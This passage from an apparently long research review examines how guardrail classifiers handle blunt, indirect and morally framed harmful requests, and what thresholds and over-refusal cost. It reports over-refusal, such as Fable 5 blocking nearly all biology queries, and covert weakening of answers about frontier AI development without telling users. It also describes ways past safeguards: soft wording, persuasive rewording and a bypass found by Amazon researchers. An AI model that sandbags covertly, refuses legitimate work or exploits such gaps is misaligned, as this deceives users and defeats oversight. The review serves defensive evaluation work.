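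Persuasive requests were a partial exception. The models refused fewer than 5% of the 750 harmful requests that came with a legitimising argument. The best monitors reading the end of the request did better, but still caught at most 26%. In all 15 models, a probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class also ranked these requests better than the text classifier did. The activations therefore seem to keep some trace of the harmful request. The arguments came from SORRY-Bench, whose persuasive rewordings are not specifically moral.

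Training a monitor to ignore one surface feature can make it react to another. Some of the larger training sets included many harmless requests that sounded alarming, such as an order to "assassinate" procrastination. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only such requests, the probe caught far more harmful requests than the models refused. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused 4%.

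### Wording, harm and wrongdoing

Blunt wording raises Qwen3Guard's estimate of harm, and softer wording lowers the harm reading in both guards that Karne examined. Neither finding shows that guards detect alarming wording more than wrongdoing.

Karne reports shifting only harmful requests, so the steering experiment doesn't show whether bluntness alone is enough for an unsafe verdict or only strengthens signs of harm that the guard has already detected. Applying the same shift to ordinary questions about cooking or travel would help settle this. If the guard flagged those too, bluntness alone would be enough.

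Results on harmless prompts favour the second possibility. At Karne's thresholds, the four guards flagged between 0% and 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words. The threshold matters, though. WildGuard flagged none of the XSTest prompts at Karne's stricter threshold, but in the comparison by Lek and colleagues, it wrongly flagged 23% of another set of harmless requests with alarming cues at its usual threshold of 0.5. Alarming words seem to raise a guard's score, but not always enough for it to flag the prompt.

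General language models can also distinguish harm from violent wording to some extent. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a harm signal from a few words about weapons and violence and tested it on eight models. The signal separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99. When the harmless prompts used violent wording, the AUROC fell to between 0.86 and 0.95 in seven of the models and to 0.79 in the eighth. This test covered false alarms on violent wording, so it doesn't show whether the signal would detect harm that is only implied.

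Wrongdoing is broader than what any of the guard experiments measured. Their harm directions come from prompts that people or models had labelled harmful, mostly under content policies about crime, violence and abuse. A guard could recognise everything these policies prohibit without representing betrayal of a friend as wrong. Nobody seems to have repeated Reblitz-Richardson's patching test on a guard, so it is unknown whether any guard uses moral representations to reach its verdict.

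Moral appeals are also untested at this level. When the grandson says he means to trick his grandmother, his blunt wording should produce a high harm reading, but his complaint about fairness might lower it, raise it or leave it unchanged. Researchers could use Karne's method to measure this. They would record the average shift in a guard's activations when a request includes a moral reason, add that shift to its activations on other harmful requests, and check whether it flags fewer of them, with harmless requests as a control.

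## Harmless requests that get blocked and the choice of threshold

An operator can make a guard catch more indirect requests by lowering its threshold, but this also blocks more harmless requests. The size of that increase depends heavily on what the harmless requests look like, and the published tests cover those with alarming vocabulary much better than they cover sincere moral questions.

### Tests of over-refusal

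An over-refusal test gives a guard harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and counts how many it flags. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that use alarming words in harmless ways, such as the question about killing a Python process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts so that a guard can't do well by passing everything.

NotInject tests for a narrower fault. Its 339 harmless prompts contain words typical of prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into a text to take control of an AI system. A third of the prompts have one trigger word, a third have two and a third have three. OR-Bench contains harmless requests close to harmful topics, and developers also use it as a source of hard negatives for training. Karne describes the OR-Bench prompts as indirect, so they test more than a guard's reaction to single words.

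XSTest and NotInject mainly test whether a guard blocks harmless prompts because of their vocabulary. None of the three sets focuses on sincere moral questions, and none of the results below includes a separate error rate for them. A guard could allow every question about killing Python processes and still block the daughter who asks about secretly moving her mother's savings, because her message does describe secrecy and a vulnerable parent.

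Lek and colleagues also tested guards on PHTest, a set of prompts that look unsafe, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The set separates harmless prompts from controversial ones, and they used only the harmless ones. This makes the error rate easier to interpret, but it leaves out prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, which would include many moral questions.

The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each guard flagged. Ranges cover different sizes of the same guard.

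| Guard | NotInject, one trigger word | NotInject, three trigger words | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 10.6% | 27–72% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.5% | 20–32% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 2.7% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0.9% | 5% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 2–10% |

The number of NotInject prompts that Granite Guardian flagged rose from two to 12 out of 113, which is unlikely to be chance alone. The other increases involve four prompts or fewer. A good result on NotInject is also weak evidence of a good result on PHTest, since WildGuard flagged at most 2.7% of NotInject prompts but 23% of PHTest prompts.

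A guard can have few false positives just because it rarely flags anything. The smallest ShieldGemma flagged only 2.5% of PHTest, but its F1 on ToxicChat, the set of real chatbot messages, was 0.17.

A threshold somewhat above the usual 0.5 would probably have prevented many of Granite Guardian's 12 wrong flags, which had an average confidence of 71%. Llama Guard 4's three wrong flags would be harder to remove this way because their average confidence was 90%.

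### What a 1% false positive rate means in real traffic

Suppose a guard screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and has a false positive rate of 1%. It wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. The share of its flags that are correct is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1{,}000 \times \text{recall}}{1{,}000 \times \text{recall} + 9{,}990}$$

The next table uses the rates at which Llama Guard 3 flagged blunt and indirect requests in Karne's experiment, 94% and 15%.

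| | All harmful requests blunt | All harmful requests indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 940 | 150 |
| Harmful requests missed | 60 | 850 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.6% | 1.5% |

Even when every harmful request is blunt, more than nine in ten flags are wrong, with about 11 harmless requests flagged for each harmful one caught. When the harmful requests are indirect, the classifier flags just as many harmless requests but catches fewer harmful ones, so the ratio rises to about 67 to one.

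A guardrail prevents a leak only when it blocks a harmful request that the target model would have answered. At the rates Karne found for Gemma and Llama Guard 3, the guardrail would prevent about nine leaks per 1,000 blunt requests and about 22 per 1,000 indirect ones, while wrongly flagging the 9,990 harmless requests. The blunt figure is rough because it rests on only 12 answered requests, but both figures are far smaller than the number of wrong flags.

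### What a lower threshold costs

Karne set each guard's threshold at six levels, letting it flag between 0.1% and 10% of ordinary prompts. The most detailed results are for Qwen3Guard. The table gives its recall on 105 indirect requests that Gemma answered and its false positive rate on XSTest. The last column is calculated from Karne's figures, assuming that one request in 1,000 is harmful and of this indirect kind.

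| Ordinary prompts flagged | Recall on answered indirect requests | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Extra wrong flags per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0% | about 50 |
| 1% | 24% | 0.4% | about 30 |
| 2% | 45% | 1.6% | about 50 |
| 5% | 62% | 8.0% | about 180 |
| 10% | 68% | 11.2% | about 830 |

Going from 1% to 2% nearly doubles recall, with about 50 wrong flags for each additional harmful request caught. Going from 5% to 10% adds only six percentage points of recall, with about 830 wrong flags for each additional catch. The 830 figure is imprecise because six points is only about six requests, but the returns clearly diminish.

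Between the 1% and 5% settings, false positives on ordinary prompts rise fivefold, while those on XSTest rise from 1 of 250 prompts to 20 of 250. The extra false positives therefore affect people whose harmless requests contain alarming words much more than they affect the average user.

The same change helps other guards to different degrees. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly, WildGuard let through 177 at the 1% setting and 39 at 10%. Llama Guard 3 let through 321 at 1% and still let through 272, or 79%, at 10%. On average, the four guards let through more than a third of these requests even at 10%.

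Lower thresholds also narrowed the gap in recall between requests that Gemma refused and those it answered, but never closed it. At the 0.1% setting, a guard's recall was on average 3.5 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones, and at 10% it was 1.7 times as high. The 3.5 average seems to leave out Qwen3Guard, which caught none of the answered requests at the 0.1% setting and so had no defined ratio. For the other three guards, the average fell from 3.5 to 1.8.

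The guards also varied widely around the mean. At 10%, WildGuard's ratio was 1.1, close to parity, while Llama Guard 3's was 3.1. The narrowing is partly arithmetic, because a guard that flags nearly everything has a recall near 100% on both groups.

No threshold can block a harmful request and allow a harmless one if the guard gives the harmless one a higher score. Suppose the grandson's request for help with fraud, which he presents as justified, scores 0.40 and the daughter's harmless question scores 0.45. Any threshold low enough to block his request also blocks her question. Only a better guard or more information about the two users would help.

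### A threshold set on the wrong traffic

A threshold that flags 1% of one service's harmless requests may flag a much larger share of another's. Karne applied the thresholds set on WildChat to LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. They flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of its prompts, depending on the guard or probe. In the example above, an operator who planned for about 10,000 wrong flags would get 20,000 to 36,000.

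Restoring the 1% false-positive rate on the new traffic requires a higher threshold, which lets more harmful requests through. Of the 344 harmful requests, Qwen3Guard let through 330, up from 245, and WildGuard let through 258, up from 177.

The two collections differ in several ways that could explain this. English prompts make up 79% of the LMSYS pool and 46% of the WildChat pool, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain markers for removed personal information. Karne dropped conversations from both pools if they had already been flagged as toxic. A live service can't filter its traffic this way in advance, so its false positive rate could be even higher.

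### How the errors of different guards compare

Guards also differ in whether they tend to block too much or too little at their usual settings. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on English and Chinese prompts. The unsafe prompts came from a safety test set, and many were disguised with jailbreak techniques. The harmless prompts came mostly from WildChat.

PolyGuard-8B, a multilingual guard from Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, had the best balance on prompts. It missed 9.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the safe ones. About half the prompts in the test were unsafe. In traffic with one harmful request in 1,000, the same rates would produce about 91,000 wrong flags per million requests, and only about 1% of all flags would be correct.

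WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 (8B), Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's guard and gpt-oss-safeguard leaned towards missing harmful requests rather than blocking harmless ones. Wu and colleagues report that ShieldGemma leaned heavily towards blocking harmless requests, which conflicts with its low false-positive rates on NotInject and PHTest.

Wu and colleagues' figures give some reason to doubt their ShieldGemma result. PolyGuard's error rates imply that about 53% of the prompts were unsafe, so flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of about 0.70. The two ShieldGemma models scored 0.49 and 0.60. They also found that ShieldGemma's recall was much higher than its precision, so the smaller model's precision must have been below 49%, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. The instructions the model received, or the way the researchers interpreted its answers, may not have suited it.

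One of the nine risk categories in *TRACE* covers ethics and morality, but the overall error rates combine it with the others. In the one example that comes closer to everyday moral questions, *TRACE* reports that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged harmless questions about investment products as unqualified financial advice, because the policy listed inappropriate suggestions about finance. The model could flag the daughter's question about her mother's savings under the same rule.

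Speed and price also limit which guard an operator can use. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false positives, speed and cost. Some were dedicated guards, and others were general language models told to act as guards. For screening requests, three systems formed the leading group:

| System | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per request | Cost per million requests |
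|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $129, or $4 in batches |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $64 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $29 |

Only Qwen3Guard is a dedicated guard, while the other two are general models from OpenAI and Mistral. The differences in recall between the three are not statistically significant, so speed, price and false positives are better grounds for choosing. Across all the systems, dedicated guards were typically about five times as fast as general models on this kind of task.

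The near-zero false positive rates are little evidence of how the classifiers handle subtle requests, because Waibl and colleagues deliberately excluded borderline prompts and used 300 that were plainly harmless. Even for prompts like these, zero errors in 300 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, or roughly 10,000 wrong flags in a million such requests.

A false positive rate means little without a description of the harmless material tested, as Qwen3Guard's results show. With its middle label, "controversial", counted as unsafe, the 8B version flagged none of those 300 prompts but 20% of PHTest. The 4B version flagged 46% of the samples labelled safe in the mostly web text that Harsh and colleagues used.

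False positives were much more common when Waibl and colleagues rewrote harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak. Five detectors built for jailbreaks and prompt injection had a median false positive rate of 50.4% on these requests, compared with 14.2% for general models. The commercial detector Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful requests in jailbreak form but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones.

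Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the detector's purpose. Waibl and colleagues counted a harmless request in a jailbreak's form as harmless, but an operator might want to know about every jailbreak attempt, whatever its aim. Their rule makes more sense for moral questions, because people often present a sincere dilemma as a hypothetical case. Some jailbreaks take the same form, so a detector that reacts to the form could block sincere questions.

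Newer general models seem to raise fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while recall barely changed (77.7%, compared with 76.6%). Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of models. The newer or larger model had the lower false positive rate in five pairs, but it also had lower recall in three of those five.

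### How people react to a refusal

The harm from a wrong block also depends on what the user receives instead of an answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate a total of 3,840 replies from a chat assistant. Each participant read a neutral-sounding question, an assigned benign or malicious motive for asking it, and a reply written in advance. For example, one question asked for classic jokes, and the motive was either to use them in a light-hearted book or to adapt them into something offensive.

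The replies took five forms: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and a full answer. In partial compliance, the reply gave general information on the subject but left out usable details without saying so.

Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial compliance came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with a reason and redirections fell between partial compliance and flat refusal. Overall, the assigned motive had little effect on ratings, and participants' expectations of the reply mattered much more.

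The study tested replies from a chat model, not blocks by a separate guard. When an input guard blocks a message, the user typically gets a fixed notice, which is closest to the flat refusal, the form participants liked least. A guard can't write a partial answer itself, so the operator would have to send the flagged request to a language model with instructions to keep the answer general.

Partial compliance also has a drawback that satisfaction ratings may not show. If the assistant gave the daughter some pleasant remarks about talking to relatives about money, she might not realise that it had withheld an answer to her question. If it refused and gave a reason, she would at least know to look elsewhere.

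The participants were also playing roles. Someone who really needs help with a parent's dementia might react more strongly to a refusal, or see through a vague reply more quickly. Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that participants kept to their assigned motives, which may be one reason the motives had so little effect.

### Strict and permissive settings

A strict setting uses a low threshold and flags more requests, while a permissive setting uses a high one and flags fewer. The choice depends on how bad a missed request is compared with a wrong block. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C the cost of blocking a harmless request and H the harm that a correct block prevents. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected benefit, pH, is greater than the expected cost, (1 − p)C, which means when

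$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the guard should flag requests that are more likely harmful than not. If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad, the guard should flag any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

Supporters of a strict setting can argue that H is often far larger than C. Someone wrongly blocked can usually rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but the victim of a fraud may never recover the money. The guard is most useful for catching indirect requests, and a high threshold misses most of them. Karne's results for WildGuard show that a lower threshold can catch many more.

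Supporters of a permissive setting can reply that H is smaller than it looks. A block prevents harm only if the target model would have answered and the answer would have been of real help. People with harmful aims can also rephrase, and they have more reason to keep trying than someone with a passing question. Wrong blocks mostly affect people who ask about difficult subjects, including victims, carers and people trying to decide what is right.

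Both arguments are sound for some kinds of harm, so a single threshold is hard to defend. Wrongly blocking 830 requests to catch one more harmful one might be acceptable if that request could contribute to mass deaths, but even 30 would probably be too many to catch a request for help manipulating a sister into paying for a holiday. The case for a permissive threshold is strongest for everyday moral matters, where the harm is usually limited and harmless questions often resemble harmful ones. If a guard scores each category separately, operators can set a different threshold for each.

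The formula requires an estimate of p, and a guard's score is a poor one. Lek and colleagues measured the mismatch using expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a guard is 90% confident in 100 verdicts but only 70 are correct, the gap for that group is 0.20. Across seven test sets, the average error was 0.14 for Qwen3Guard (8B), 0.11 for WildGuard and 0.09 for their own LLaDA-Guard. On PHTest's harmless prompts, the error was about 0.24 for both Qwen3Guard and WildGuard.

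Even a perfectly calibrated score would overstate the probability of harm if harmful requests were rarer in use than in the calibration data. Suppose a guard's scores are accurate for a mixture in which half the requests are harmful. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is harmful. In traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%, and more than 99% of requests with that score would be harmless.

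## Evidence from deployed systems

Evidence from real products comes mainly from a collection of chatbot failures that researchers later ran through moderation systems, and from what Anthropic has published about the classifiers it launched with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first source mostly concerns bad replies, and the second shows the downsides of blocking whole technical subjects. Neither measures how guardrail classifiers handle moral appeals.

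### Real failures run through ten moderation systems

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reports of chatbot failures from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites. They kept 68 that could have harmed the company running the chatbot and for which much or all of the conversation was public. They made a corrected copy of each conversation by having GPT-4o draft better replies, which they edited by hand, and leaving the user's messages unchanged. A good guardrail classifier would flag the original conversation and pass the corrected copy.

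Le Jeune and colleagues sorted the failures by type of hazard, but their examples include both overt and subtle ones. Microsoft's chatbot Tay overtly denied the Holocaust in 2016, telling a user that it "was made up". Air Canada's chatbot made false claims about a discount, and a customer overpaid. This failure was subtle because only someone who knew the airline's rules could tell that the reply was wrong. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation or fabrication, so many were probably subtle in this sense. Few of the incidents began with a harmful request. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of them to flaws in the model and 15% to deliberate abuse.

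None of the ten moderation systems could process a whole conversation, so Le Jeune and colleagues checked each message separately and counted a conversation as flagged if any of its messages was flagged.

| System | Failures flagged, of 68 | Corrected copies flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
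| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 (0%) |
| Perspective API | 7 (10%) | 0 (0%) |

The false positive rates in the last column are calculated from the published counts. Le Jeune and colleagues report different rates because they divided the number of false positives by all flags instead of by the 68 corrected conversations. Dividing by 68 raises LLM Guard's rate from 40% to 51% and lowers Llama Guard's from 29% to 18%.

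Lakera flagged nearly as many corrected conversations as failures, so its flags were a poor indicator of whether a chatbot had misbehaved. Azure's service caught almost half of the failures and raised only one false flag. Even these figures may overstate the systems' performance, because a flag on a user's message counted as a catch in the original conversations, but only flags on the chatbot's messages counted in the corrected copies. A system that reacted to an alarming question could therefore be credited with a catch on the original and avoid a false positive on the copy, though the question was the same in both.

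General language models did much better than the guards. GPT-4o flagged 61 failures and five corrected copies, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 60 failures and three corrected copies. But they were given the whole conversation and a list of RealHarm's own hazard categories, which include brand damage and unauthorised promises. Most guards have no rule against promising a false discount. The gap reflects differences in context and policy at least as much as skill at detecting subtle harm.

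With 68 failures, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark. They don't break the results down by hazard, so their results don't show whether the guards missed subtle failures more often than overt ones. The collection also omits every failure that a filter stopped before it reached a user, so the detection rates are more comparable to Karne's recall on answered requests than to recall on all harmful requests.

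### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When they flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and Anthropic notified the user. Developers using Fable's API got a refusal unless they had switched on this fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

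Anthropic treated requests about building frontier AI differently. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable could deliberately weaken its answers to these requests without telling users, and that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that a tool should either do what they asked or openly refuse. By September, an Anthropic help page listed frontier model development among the subjects on which classifiers refuse requests.

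For cybersecurity, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and should not block, in four tiers:

| Tier | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Making ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching | Allow |

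The same document puts fraud and scams outside the scope of the cybersecurity classifiers unless they involve malware, although other classifiers may cover them. The cybersecurity classifiers were therefore not built to stop the grandson who wants his grandmother's savings. Their record shows the drawbacks of broad coverage in dangerous technical fields, but it doesn't measure how well they handle moral framing.

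Anthropic's approach to high-risk work is relevant to any request that includes a justification. Anthropic says a legitimate penetration test differs from an attack in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. A classifier can't check either from a message, so Anthropic chose to block both tests and attacks until it could limit access to people it had verified. Under that rule, a good reason written into the request isn't supposed to change the verdict. This means the classifier doesn't have to judge whether the reason is true, but it also blocks people who are telling the truth.

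Falling back to an older model would be a poor safeguard against everyday wrongdoing. The user loses access to Fable's extra ability in biology or hacking but may still get an answer from the older model. Tricking a relative takes no expert knowledge, so a slightly weaker model's answer could do just as much harm.

### Blocked researchers and trigger rates

Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program for analysing RNA sequencing data. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable on its release to plan a rewrite of the program in another programming language. The task was software engineering, though its subject was genetics, and Fable's classifier immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already converted several other programs from the lab with the help of Opus models.

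This may have been deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic argued that biological misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It acknowledged that legitimate users would find the blocks frustrating.

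At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it is not a false positive rate. It also counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, a 5% session rate would mean that the classifiers flagged about 0.26% of requests.

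Outside testers found much higher rates on technical material. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports these results:

| Tester or test | Share of tasks refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, a mixture of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

An average over all users is therefore a poor guide to a biologist's experience. Vals AI also scored Fable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy was 93% when Opus answered the blocked questions and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Since these are exam questions, most of the refusals were presumably over-refusals, although Anthropic's policy at the time called for many of them.

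### Changes up to Fable 5.2

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on July 1 with an additional classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic found that several weaker models could reproduce Fable's results from the Amazon report, so this failure of the safeguards seems to have added little danger.

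Later updates went the other way:

| Date in 2026 | Update | Reported change in blocks |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | Biology down about 85% |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Cybersecurity down about 60% for some users |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | All blocks down about 55%, cybersecurity about 60%, biology about 40% |

The September figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and the November figures come from Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Axios also reports an 85% fall for biology in September. That figure is probably the August reduction reported again, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the model's biology safeguards as the same as Fable 5's. Commercial pressure may have contributed to these changes. The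 founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

If the two cybersecurity figures measured the same thing, blocks would have fallen to 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of their level under Fable 5. However, blocks can fall because the classifier improved or because the policy narrowed, and here both happened. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes Anthropic as saying that false positives fell by 60% partly because users may now look for software vulnerabilities with the model. According to the system card, this applies to source code, and searching compiled programs is still blocked. For biology, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to detail which benign uses are exempt, then retrained it on new examples.

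The policy also determines which blocks count as mistakes. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. The policy covers these requests even when they come from a virologist with an honest purpose, so Anthropic would count blocking them as correct. This may help explain why its help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September. According to the same page, users pay for requests that the biology classifier blocks before any answer appears, but not for requests blocked at that stage in some other categories.

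Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes verification programs for organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, through which professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. When anyone else triggers a classifier, Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers biology requests.

Anthropic has published less about harmful requests that get through. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" an internal test of harmful cybersecurity exchanges, meaning they caught nearly everything in it, so the test no longer shows where they fail. The test is also Anthropic's own, and its results are grouped by type of cyber harm, not by how openly a request stated its aim.

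Because of their design, these classifiers may be less affected by soft wording than the guards Karne tested. A probe first checks all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity, and a language model then examines only what the probe passes on. The probe has to recognise only the subject of a request, such as hacking, which is usually easier than recognising a harmful aim, even when the request is vague. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have published a test of these classifiers on matched blunt and indirect requests.

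### Whether the guard or the model refused

Results from a deployed system usually reflect both the guard and the target model. In Anthropic's launch tests, for example, an outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. The result doesn't show how many of those requests the classifiers stopped and how many the model would have declined by itself.

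Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how to separate the two. A guard that blocks a request returns a fixed notice, and the model never answers. Researchers can therefore count the notices, B, count the model's own refusals among the remaining replies, R, and calculate the guard's share:

$$\text{guard's share of refusals} = \frac{B}{B + R}$$

In one experiment, WildGuard screened requests to two open models, with 100 harmful requests in each condition. The conditions differed only in the material available to the guard.

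| What the guard received | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last condition can occur in research but not in a real product, because an operator never has the undisguised version of a request. Zhang and colleagues found that several released test programs store only one version of each request, so a researcher can give the guard the plain text without noticing.

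A second comparison shows how a model's own refusals can hide a guard's failure. The harmful requests were in images, which one guard could process and the other, which was text-only, could not. With the same model behind both guards, the first system refused 100 of 100 requests and the text-only system refused 91. The first guard produced 99 of its system's refusals. The text-only guard produced none, and the model made all 91. The text-only guard did not block harmless images either, so it failed because it never received the image content, rather than because it misjudged it.

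The difference became visible when Zhang and colleagues used a model that answered such requests more readily. Without a guard, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests. The guard that could process images cut this to 2%, while the rates with two text-only guards were 59% and 61%.

A guard can account for a high share of refusals and still add little benefit, because the model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. To measure the benefit, an operator would also have to run the model without the guard, and would hesitate to do that with real users.

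### Misses in live traffic

A drop in blocked requests does not show whether a guardrail has become more accurate, because the harmful requests it misses look like any other conversation. If a service goes from 1,000 blocks a day to 450, it may have stopped wrongly blocking 550 harmless requests, or some of those 550 may be harmful requests that it used to catch. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but the block counts alone could not establish that.

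An operator could estimate misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged requests, but the sample would have to be large. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the guard catches half of them, about one unflagged request in 2,000 is a miss, so reviewers would need to read around 200,000 to find 100 misses. Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable and Mythos for 30 days to detect new attacks and reduce false positives, so it has material for such a review. It acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, but its announcements from June to August don't include a miss rate in actual use.

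Reviewers would also have trouble with the subtlest cases, such as the grandson's indirect question about loans, because its aim is unclear from the message alone. Earlier messages or a later complaint from a victim might help, but most operators would never receive such a complaint.

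## Training and design changes that have been tested

Retraining has improved the detection of indirect requests more than any other change tested. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard and raised its recall from 24% to nearly 90% on indirect requests that the target model answered, though the retrained guard flagged more harmless requests that contain alarming words. Guards that write out their reasoning have gained little on standard tests and take much longer. Combining several guards barely helped. These experiments concern indirect wording or harmful content in general, and none isolates the effect of a moral appeal.

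### Retraining on three wordings

Karne split the 647 harmful requests into 450 for training and 197 for testing, keeping all three wordings of a request in the same set. Each retrained guard got a new threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The main test used 105 indirect requests that Gemma had answered and the guard had not seen in training. The table's last column covers the persuasive requests from SORRY-Bench.

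| Training data | Recall, answered indirect requests | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Recall, persuasive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 12% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 58% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 36% |
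| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 4% |
| Harmful and harmless in three wordings, plus matched negatives and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 23% |

Training on the original wordings helped somewhat, but the guard began to flag harmless uses of alarming words. These words were common in the harmful examples and almost absent from the harmless ones, so the guard could predict the label from vocabulary alone.

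Adding the other two wordings of each harmful request to the training data raised recall to 98%, but the guard also flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, compared with 0.7% of the same prompts in their original wording. Every indirect example in the training data was harmful, and Karne concludes that the guard had learned to treat indirectness itself as a sign of harm.

Another possible explanation is that the guard learned partly to recognise a language model's writing style. A language model wrote nearly all of the indirect harmful examples, while the harmless examples were real messages to ChatGPT. The indirect harmless prompts in the test shared the model's style.

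Karne next addressed both explanations by rewriting 450 harmless prompts in the same three wordings and using them as the harmless examples, so that neither indirectness nor machine-written style could predict the label. False positives on indirect harmless prompts fell to 1.1%, while recall fell only to 89%.

The same language model wrote the test requests, so the 89% may overstate how well the guard would handle indirect requests from real people. Results on 24 outside test sets are better evidence of a general improvement. Average recall on them rose from 44% to 55%, a much smaller gain.

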